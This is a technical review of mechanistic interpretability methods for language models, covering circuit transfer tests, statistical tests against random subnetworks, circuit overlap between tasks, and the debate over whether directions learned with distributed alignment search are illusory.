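Each prompt has one of two cues, then a list of six random tokens, then a query that repeats one of them. Under the first cue, the model has to give the token that followed the query in the list. Under the second, it has to ignore the list and give the query's partner from a fixed table it memorised in training. For the list "k d m r t b" and the query "m", the right answer is "r" under the first cue. Under the second it might be "w", whatever the list. So two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

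Seven of the ten models reached at least 99% accuracy on both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules depended on different parts of each model. They mean-ablated all the attention heads after the first layer and, in a separate test, all the MLPs after the first layer. One ablation had to reduce accuracy on one rule by at least 0.5 and leave accuracy on the other rule within 0.1 of its normal level. The other ablation had to do the reverse.

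Six of the seven models passed. The researchers excluded the seventh because it also used attention for the table rule. In one of the six, removing the heads reduced accuracy on the copying rule from 1.00 to 0.00 but did not change accuracy on the table rule, which stayed at 1.00. Removing the MLPs reduced accuracy on the table rule to 0.20 and left accuracy on the copying rule at 0.99.

They ran the same search and transfer tests on the six remaining models, with pass marks set in advance, and all six passed:

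| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Jaccard index expected from circuit size alone | – | 0.141 |
| Circuit accuracy | 0.999 | 0.577 |

Accuracy here is measured on a choice between the two rules' answers, so guessing would score 0.5. A circuit for one rule is nearly useless for the other.

The circuits share more edges than the overlap index of 0.211 suggests, because they differ in size. Copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and table circuits had 29 to 47. At the midpoints of these ranges, 82 and 38 edges, the index can't exceed 0.46, and a value of 0.211 means about 21 shared edges. More than half of the table circuit's edges would then also be in the copying circuit, yet the function doesn't transfer.

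In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands transferred well, although their overlap of 0.366 was not much higher than the 0.211 between circuits for different rules. The two cases differ structurally in how far overlap fell below the level found between repeated searches. Changing the rule lowered it from 0.789 to 0.211, whereas changing the band lowered it only from 0.385 to 0.366.

The control shows that the method can distinguish a rule that depends on attention from one that depends on MLPs, which is a very large difference. It doesn't show that the method would distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their components, or detect a second mechanism that a pretrained model uses on only a few prompts.

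Whether the test can detect smaller differences depends on its statistical power. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate an 80% chance of detecting an average own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. This estimate assumes that the 15 comparisons for each model are independent, but some share circuits and a draw of prompts, so the smallest detectable advantage may be larger. Larger effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In Pythia-1.4B, the average own-band advantage is only 2.3 percentage points, although borrowed circuits lose 11 points on rare words.

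### Changing the words or changing the sentence

Switching between frequency bands changes the words in a prompt but not the positions of the relevant ones. A different template can move the word that decides the answer, so the model may need different steps to use it. The results for frequency bands therefore don't show whether the nearly separate circuits that Wu and colleagues found for two groups of agreement templates do the same computation.

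Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement, again varying word frequency. Circuits found in one frequency band transferred well to the others. Their advantage on their own band was at most 0.019 and was statistically significant in only one of the five models. A core of edges found in at least three conditions recovered between 99.6% and 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average. These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' agreement results because the prompts differed. Every prompt in Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests had another noun between the subject and the verb, while Wu and colleagues' templates also include prompts that end with the subject.

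One of the copying experiments came closer to a change of template by removing the ten distractors, which shortened the list from 21 words to 11. The researchers then searched for new circuits in Pythia-160M. The short-list circuit got 80.4% of long lists right, compared with 92.4% for the long-list circuit. On short lists, the long-list circuit got 88.9% right, compared with 82.7% for the short-list circuit. Changing only the length therefore made transfer better in one direction than in the other, and the reported transfer of 96.7% averages the two.

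Few of the studies that varied the prompt itself ran circuits on each other's prompts:

| Study | What changed | Cross-condition test |
|---|---|---|
| *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | Wording and name order | None |
| Sun | Number of digits | None |
| Nainani and colleagues | Repeated names | Original circuit on two variants |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | One pair of prompts |
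| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | 136 pairs of variants |

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out tests missing from the first two studies. The circuit families in those studies may reflect different mechanisms, but some of the circuits could be interchangeable. Nainani and colleagues' test is hard to interpret because their ablation revealed the answer.

Rai and colleagues provide the best evidence that changing a prompt can require a different circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the third object in a list had a faithfulness of only 0.39 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on the eighth-object questions scored 0.93. The gap of 0.54 is far larger than the 0.05 they allowed for sampling noise. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46, which is higher than the overlap between bands in Pythia-1.4B, where transfer mostly succeeded.

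They list this pair as failing in both directions, but the reverse direction is less clear. The eighth-object circuit scored 0.96 on third-object questions, which is closer to the ideal of 1 than the native circuit's 1.08, but this is a failure under their one-sided rule. Judged by distance from 1, the pair transfers in that direction only.

For the agreement templates, the only evidence is still the single pair that Wu and colleagues tested. The circuit from the teachers prompt, which ends in the noun, mostly worked on the senators prompt, but the senators circuit failed on the teachers prompt. These results fit poorly with the idea that only one group has to move information from an earlier noun, because if that were the difference, the teachers circuit should have failed on the senators prompt.

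Researchers could test whether the circuits reflect different mechanisms or are interchangeable by repeating the search several times within each group of templates and running every circuit on both groups at the edge level. They would also have to report the model's score on the corrupted prompts, which is missing for the agreement pair. If circuits found on one group did as well on the other group as circuits from repeated searches on that other group, the difference in structure would not be evidence of a different mechanism.

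Token positions would complicate this test. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC in a way that keeps or removes an edge at all positions at once. If two templates use the same edge at different positions, a borrowed circuit preserves both uses, so transfer may look better than it is. The copying task's fixed layout limits this problem. Across templates, researchers would have to match positions by role, such as "the subject" or "the last word", before deciding which edges to keep.

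## Comparing published circuits with random subnetworks and with circuits for other tasks

A circuit's score on a new template is hard to interpret without knowing how other parts of the same model would score there. Researchers can compare the circuit with random subnetworks or with circuits for other tasks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used random subnetworks for comparison in two of the five statistical tests they ran on six published circuits.

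Two of the circuits are from the tiny transformers compiled from programs, so researchers know their correct edges. Three others are the IOI, year-comparison and docstring circuits. The sixth, in a two-layer model, continues repeated text, a task called induction. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley". Shi and colleagues tested each circuit on its original kind of prompt, so they did not test transfer. The same tests would work on new templates.

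### Three strict tests

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit gets a higher task score than the full model. If the two are equivalent, this should happen on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points either way, so a circuit fails only if the data rule out a true rate between 40% and 60%.

For the independence test, they removed the circuit from the model. If the circuit contains all the information relevant to the task, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score. They measured how strongly the two sets of scores were related, then shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts many times to see how strong a relationship arises by chance.

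The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the added edges, and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this for 1,000 to 10,000 random edges. An edge of the published circuit counts as unnecessary if its effect clearly fails to exceed 90% of these random effects. The circuit fails the test if any of its edges is unnecessary.

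The percentages in the table are the shares of prompts on which the circuit outscored the model. The compiled circuits give exactly the same output as their models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Pass | Pass (p = 1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |
| Year comparison | Fail (7%) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |
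| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |

Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as minimal in their main text, but write in an appendix that only the induction and compiled circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones.

The equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, not on the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scores far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. The result also depends on the ablation. The IOI circuit scored higher than the model on only 24% of prompts in this test, whereas the edge ablation that Miller and colleagues used raised its average recovery to nearly 150%.

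The equivalence and independence tests are easier to pass with less data, because a circuit passes unless the data show a clear violation. A circuit that outscored the model on two of ten prompts would pass the equivalence test (p = 0.18), but one that did so on 200 of 1,000 would clearly fail. The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because its dataset has only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real violation.

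Minimality matters for comparisons between templates because unnecessary edges can make two circuits look more different than they are. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the year-comparison circuit, and about 20% from the IOI circuit, without making either less faithful. Suppose searches on two templates each return 100 edges, made up of the same 50 necessary edges and 50 arbitrary ones. If the two searches share none of the arbitrary edges, the Jaccard index is 50/150, or 0.33, even though the necessary edges are identical.

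### Two looser tests

The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits, using the average squared gap between each circuit's task score and the model's. The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random circuits.

Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by joining random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had the required number of edges. They drew 100 random circuits for each test. To pass, a published circuit had to beat significantly more than 90% of random circuits at the 5% level, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100.

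| Circuit | Size of random circuits it beats on faithfulness | Worse to remove than random edges outside the circuit | Worse to remove than random edges from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 30% of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | 30% of the model | Yes | No |
| Year comparison | 90% of the model | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | 90% of the model | Yes | Yes |

The IOI circuit is more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. A circuit that large can still fail because it lacks one important edge. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given set of 50 edges only 0.5% of the time, but all of a set of ten edges 35% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real random circuits consist of whole paths. But they show why a published circuit with many edges can be more faithful than very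 large random circuits, and why the table doesn't establish that the IOI circuit is better than the induction circuit.

Shi and colleagues therefore also estimated how often a random circuit contains the whole published circuit. If the published circuit is exactly what the model uses, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit, although the two had looked similar in the sufficiency test.

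The result of the necessity test depends on the random circuits' size and on which edges they contain. Random circuits drawn from outside the published circuit are a lenient comparison, because they exclude the edges that researchers believe to be important. All four circuits passed this comparison, but the docstring circuit failed when Shi and colleagues drew random circuits of the same size from the whole model.

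In the tests of larger random circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the published circuit for IOI and year comparison. This happened when the researchers replaced the removed edges with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they used zeros. This is probably because replacing every edge gives the model's output on the corrupted prompt. In IOI, that prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so the logit difference is probably near 0, about 3.5 below its normal value. If removing only the circuit leaves edges that favour John, the logit difference might fall to −1, which counts as more damage. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

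### How many random circuits a claim needs

The calculation is the same as for held-out templates, with random circuits in their place. To claim at the 5% level that a circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits, a researcher must show that it beats all 29 of 29 randomly drawn circuits (0.9^29 = 0.047), or 45 of 46. To claim 99%, the circuit must beat all 299 of 299. Shi and colleagues used 100 draws, which could support a claim of 97% at most.

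Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, ran the sufficiency test with far fewer draws. Their search method splits activations into the part that comes from a chosen attention head and the remainder, follows both through the network, and selects the heads that contribute most. They describe the resulting circuits as "80% more faithful" than random circuits, meaning that a circuit has to be more faithful than 80% of the random ones. They report this for random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's nodes on IOI and year comparison, and up to 80% on the docstring task.

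Hsu and colleagues write that they sampled random circuits and repeated the process ten times. The claim that a circuit beats more than 80% of random circuits may well be true, but if they drew only ten random circuits of each size, even ten wins cannot support it at the 5% level. A circuit that beats exactly 80% of random circuits would win all ten comparisons 10.7% of the time. Ten wins out of ten support a claim of 74%, and a claim of 80% needs 14 wins out of 14. The researchers also tested only the most faithful circuit they had found for each task, which gives it an advantage over the random circuits unless they selected it on one set of prompts and tested it on another.

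### Why random circuits are easy to beat

Beating random circuits is weak evidence that a circuit explains a task, even when the comparison includes enough random circuits. All 75 Pythia circuits in the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues beat random circuits, including those that transferred poorly to rare words.

One reason is that most small random subnetworks lack an edge that nearly every task requires. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the edge from the input to the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small is often crucial for a faithful circuit. A random set of 5% of the edges has a 5% chance of including it. If sets without this edge fail completely, a circuit that includes it will beat about 95% of random sets even if it works only slightly. Building random circuits from complete paths, as Shi and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't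 remove it.

Circuits for other tasks are a harder comparison than random subnetworks because, like the published circuit, they contain the components that the model needs for almost any prompt. A circuit for an entirely different task could therefore also beat random subnetworks.

### Heads that two tasks share

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports the best-known case of overlap between circuits for different tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. Each prompt in the coloured-objects task gives a worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. They traced a circuit for each task in GPT-2 Medium by path patching and kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage.

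Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 are in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. The circuits share most of the heads that detect a repeated word (here "pencil") and most of the Mover Heads. They differ mainly in which heads steer the Mover Heads. IOI relies on three inhibition heads, helped by a negative head that lowers the repeated name's score, while the colour task relies on three other heads that carry information about which object the question refers to.

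GPT-2 Medium picks the right colour 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three colours. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads could help if they attended to the two wrong colours. When they forced these heads and the negative head to attend to those colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

This increase alone is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because the researchers used the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The negative head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and setting its attention alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The Mover Heads provide better evidence, because the researchers did not set their attention. When the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the Mover Heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, as expected from the IOI circuit.

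Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model reuses general building blocks, but two tasks would also share many heads if those heads mattered for almost every task. They argue that the overlap is not trivial because the year-comparison circuit shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. That evidence comes from GPT-2 small, so a circuit for an unrelated task in GPT-2 Medium, found by the same method, would have been a better control.

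### Circuits that matter for every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, preprint, first posted May 2026) compared circuits for related and unrelated tasks in five models from 2024 and 2025, each with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

For each task, the researchers searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts, keeping the top 10% of components. They scored the components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half of the searches. One version used attention heads and whole MLP layers as components, and the other used individual neurons inside the MLP layers.

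In the table, consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's components to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on 200 held-out prompts. The specificity gap is the drop from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the circuits for the other five tasks.

| Components | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
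|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. A random baseline alone would not have shown this, because for every task except Boolean logic, removing the circuit did clearly more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP layers outside it.

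Components that are necessary for every task will recur on every template, so their recurrence is not evidence that the model solves a particular task the same way on each template.

The scoring method also affected the circuits more than the task did. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of 0.23.

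MLP layers explain much of the overlap. They make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP layers. If a circuit has about 23 components and almost all are MLP layers, it has to include most of the 26, whatever the task. Any two sets of 23 MLP layers out of 26 have a Jaccard index of at least 0.77.

Removing so many layers may destroy performance on every task. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the specificity gap is also zero, even if the circuits differ in important ways. Li and Subramani report that their conclusions hold under mean ablation, but accuracy could reach zero under that method too. A comparison that removes fewer components, or leaves the MLP layers in place, would be more informative.

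The result therefore applies less directly to circuits made only of attention heads, such as the hand-built IOI circuit and those that Merullo and colleagues compared. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, only three of which are attention heads. One attends mostly to the start of the text, and the other two to whichever words are relevant to the task. The small number of shared heads suggests that two tasks don't automatically have most of their heads in common, which weakly supports Merullo and colleagues' interpretation.

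Li and Subramani also separated the components shared by each pair of circuits from those exclusive to one circuit. Removing a task's exclusive components usually damaged the other tasks about as much as its own. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So a circuit made up mostly of general components may still include some that are specific to its task.

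The neuron circuits are specific but very inconsistent, so using smaller components does not solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also tried features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into more interpretable parts. Circuits of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

### Running a circuit on another task

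Removing a circuit tests whether a task needs the circuit's components, while running the circuit by itself on another task tests whether they are enough. The two tests can give very different results.

For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness, ran it on the other tasks, and divided its score on each by the score of that task's own circuit. Every pair of circuits shared nodes, with a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25, yet most circuits for unrelated tasks scored close to zero on each other's prompts. The addition and box circuits that Rai and colleagues found also failed on each other's task.

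These results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani. If two tasks need the same general components, removing either circuit will hurt performance on both. But the general components are not enough for either task, so each circuit fails when it runs alone on the other task's prompts.

Node overlap is a useful guide to cross-task faithfulness only when it is very high or very low. The two had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks, but faithfulness varied widely among pairs with moderate overlap. For example, one circuit completes "Tirana, the capital of" with a country, and another completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". Their nodes have a Jaccard index of 0.58, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit scored only 0.20 on the category task. Two variants of the year-comparison task, one about prices and one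 about number sequences, had a similar index of 0.64, and each variant's circuit worked well on the other.

The Jaccard index also gives every component the same weight, although losing one crucial edge can make a circuit fail. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting edges by their importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with the circuit.

Circuit size also affects the comparison. The category circuit was much larger than the others, and it was also moderately faithful on subject-verb agreement and on a gender-stereotype task. A large circuit may appear to transfer to a new template only because it includes enough of the model to perform many tasks.

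To check for this, researchers could run same-sized circuits for other tasks on the new template. Suppose the circuit under test has a faithfulness of 0.80 there. If the other circuits score about 0.05, the tested circuit contains something they lack that the new template requires. If they score 0.75, nearly all of its success could come from components that the model uses for many purposes. An addition circuit would be easy for the IOI circuit to beat, while a circuit for the colour task would be much harder because it shares so many heads with the IOI circuit. If the colour circuit did equally well, the two tasks might have a mechanism in common, and the researchers would have to describe the IOI circuit more generally.

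## A strong effect from a component outside the circuit

Circuits easily beat random subnetworks partly because researchers select circuits for their large effects but don't search for good subnetworks to compare them with. The same imbalance can arise when researchers test a single site. If they train an intervention at the claimed site until it works, the same training might also work at a wrong site.

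In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched one direction in a layer of GPT-2 small outside the IOI circuit. The model's answer changed as if that layer held the information about which name to avoid.

### Patching one direction

Many researchers think that models store a piece of information along a direction, spread over many neurons, so besides whole activations they also patch single directions:

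patched activation = target activation + (p_source − p_target) × v

Here v is a unit vector along the chosen direction, and p is how far an activation extends along it. The part of the activation perpendicular to v keeps its value from the target prompt. Researchers often choose v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired answer.

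Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is always x. The third value carries x to the output. The first is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is zero for every input.

The table shows what happens when the target input is 1 and the source input is 5.

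| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second values | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the source has a component of 5/√2 and the target has 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two values. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred x. The size of the patch comes from the inputs' difference in the disconnected value, but the patch changes the output through the dormant value.

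Patching both values in full has no effect, even though this replaces everything that the direction contains. The perpendicular direction in the last row has an equal and opposite effect, so patching the two directions together cancels their effects.

### A direction in the wrong layer of GPT-2 small

The S-Inhibition Heads, in layers 7 and 8, write a signal about which name position to avoid, and the Name Movers read it. Makelov and colleagues searched for this signal in the layer 8 MLP at the last token. This MLP lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

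The researchers trained a direction with DAS on two templates and tested it on a third, with new names, places and objects. Source and target prompts in the test differed only in the order of the first two names. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

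| Patched | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

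Patching the learned direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly favored the correct name. As in the tiny network, patching part of a component had an effect that patching all of it did not.

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its hidden activations have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in this disconnected space, most of the effect disappeared. The disconnected part also distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the remainder. The remainder was only approximately dormant, since it still removed 13.5%.

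Using more dimensions did not solve the problem. A learned 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% after the researchers separated its connected and disconnected parts.

They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the real MLP's. They left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that patching caused in the random MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the direction in the real MLP had. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the patch must have succeeded because of where the layer was in the model.

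Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations vary with the information in the stream, whether or not the MLP uses it. Its output matrix can also produce any direction in the stream, including the one that later heads read, so a patch only has to connect those activations to that direction. They support this argument with theory and measurements, but demonstrate the effect itself on only two tasks.

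### Changing a fact where the model does not store it

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from 2019. For 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in MLP layers that made the model give the other fact's answer. For example, it might then complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, as did patching the direction without its disconnected part.

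This bears on ROME, a method for editing facts that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME changes the output matrix W of one MLP layer by adding a simple matrix made from two vectors, a and b:

W′ = W + abᵀ

For an activation x, the edit adds (b · x)a to the layer's output. Patching a direction v adds (p_source − p_target)Wv. Both add a vector scaled according to the activation's component along one direction.

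The researchers proved that for every such patch, some edit changes the layer's output in the same way at the patched token. The edit also applies at every other token, but this barely changed the predictions. They could also approximate real ROME edits well in layers 20 to 35 with a slightly more general single-direction intervention. This intervention had almost no effect without the disconnected part.

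Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. A dormant pathway would explain this. A successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, though using a dormant pathway isn't a defect of the edit, since an edit is meant to change the model.

### What a successful case looks like

Makelov and colleagues do not reject DAS. They used it to find a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, which the S-Inhibition Heads write to and the Name Movers read from. They recommend searching at bottlenecks like this one, because everything earlier components add at that token position has to pass through it. They also recommend evidence beyond the effect on the final answer, and they tested the direction in several ways:

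- They patched the whole activation at the site, which also changed the answer.
- They removed the part of the direction that the three main Name Movers can't read, and most of the effect remained.
- They measured activations in ordinary runs, without patching. The direction clearly separated the two name orders.
- They calculated which direction most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.
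- They checked which components write to the direction. Only the S-Inhibition Heads wrote different amounts for the two name orders.

Several of these checks require a good understanding of the circuit. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so the researchers had to use the Name Movers' inputs as a stand-in. This stand-in might be wrong for a less well understood circuit, or for a new template that may use other heads.

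### Why the developers of the method reject the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a good representation will usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore, because nothing in training prevents this. In their view, a direction that depends on a disconnected part reflects the network's geometry and isn't illusory for that reason.

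Their main example is the third value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part connected to the output weights, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with only the connected part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

The figure of 1.8 depends on whether the connected part, which is shorter than 1, is rescaled. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues did not rescale it, although Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments. With rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. A footnote in the reply says rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this calculation it makes the loss smaller.

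However, the misleading direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way and gives the same output. Without rescaling, it reaches 2.6, closer to 5 than the correct direction gets. Either way, the test fails to identify the correct direction in this network, which supports the reply's broader objection.

The test works if we treat the first two values as one component and the third as a separate path around it, like the residual stream around an MLP. The connected part of the misleading direction is then only the second value, and patching that value has no effect. So the conclusion depends on whether the boundaries between components are meaningful.

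Both sides note that rotating the tiny network's coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the one that naturally represents x. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider this unjustified because attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions.

In their reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues also object to using logit difference. The learned direction made GPT-2 small predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove about half of a logit difference while barely changing the probability, for example from 0.505 to 0.5025.

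That example doesn't resemble the IOI result. The model's average logit difference was about 3.3, and removing 46.7% of it would lower the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Counting changed answers is also too strict a measure for single components. In the reply's own experiments, a direction trained in any one head of layer 8 changed 0% of answers, even in heads 8.6 and 8.10, which belong to the circuit.

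The criticism of the fact experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass this test by always producing the answer it was trained on, without representing anything general about the fact. This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about the model's knowledge, but the experiment still shows that changing an answer by intervening at a site does not establish that the site normally supplies the answer.

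Both groups got similar measurements on IOI. In the reply's experiments, intervening along a learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers, but doing so in that layer's MLP changed only 4%. Geiger also co-wrote the International Conference on Learning Representations version of the original paper, which has the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

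The remaining dispute is whether the MLP is inactive or contains two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that the field has no agreed definition of a true mechanistic explanation, but they consider cancellation less likely, partly because the random layer worked and partly because signals would have to cancel in a great many MLP layers. The dispute has limited bearing on a claim about which component supplies the answer, because on either account the MLP's net contribution in the test did not move the answer towards the source's.

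### How often learned directions exceed the whole state

The original experiments used models from 2019. In a November 2026 preprint, *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested newer models as well and found that the problem is common. They compared learned directions with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire residual stream at the same site and requires no training.

Directions were trained with distributed alignment search (DAS) for 78 tasks in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, at every second layer and in each region of the sentence. Intervening on the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than intervening on the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the prompt could reach.

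At 4,300 sites, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. This held even when the researchers allowed for a joint effect with another region of the same layer. The direction's median effect at these sites was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt, but about one in ten effects was at least 43%.

All of these sites are in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had considered less prone to the problem than MLP layers. Searching in the residual stream is therefore not enough to avoid the problem.

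Tanyel and Ayvaz also explain mathematically why a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each part of the activation. To a first approximation:

effect of the whole = w · Δ

effect of a direction v = (w · v)(v · Δ)

largest effect of any direction = ½(w · Δ + |w| |Δ|)

For the first two values of the tiny network, Δ is (4, 0) and w is (0, 2). The effect of the whole is 0, but the largest effect of a single direction is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. The direction (1, 1)/√2 has this effect, so a search for larger effects would tend to find it. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction's effect can exceed the total only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

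DAS commonly trains the direction with cross-entropy, which keeps improving as the desired answer becomes more probable. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged whether a film review was positive or negative. Patching the whole layer-10 state at a verb produced 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching only the learned direction produced 86%. Keeping later attention patterns fixed removed nearly all of the difference. Patching a learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state because it makes a later position attend more to the patched word, as well as because it activates a dormant pathway inside an MLP.

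Testing on held-out templates doesn't reliably reveal the problem. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found still worked on an unseen template. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. On held-out IOI templates with two names, the learned directions had a larger effect than that in all 13 cases. On some other tasks, the excess often disappeared when the construction or template changed.

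Even the successful direction in GPT-2 small may have an inflated score. It removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Makelov and colleagues calculated another direction from the Name Movers' attention, without training it to change the answer, and it removed 111.5%. The learned direction is probably in the right place, but part of its larger effect may come from the training objective.

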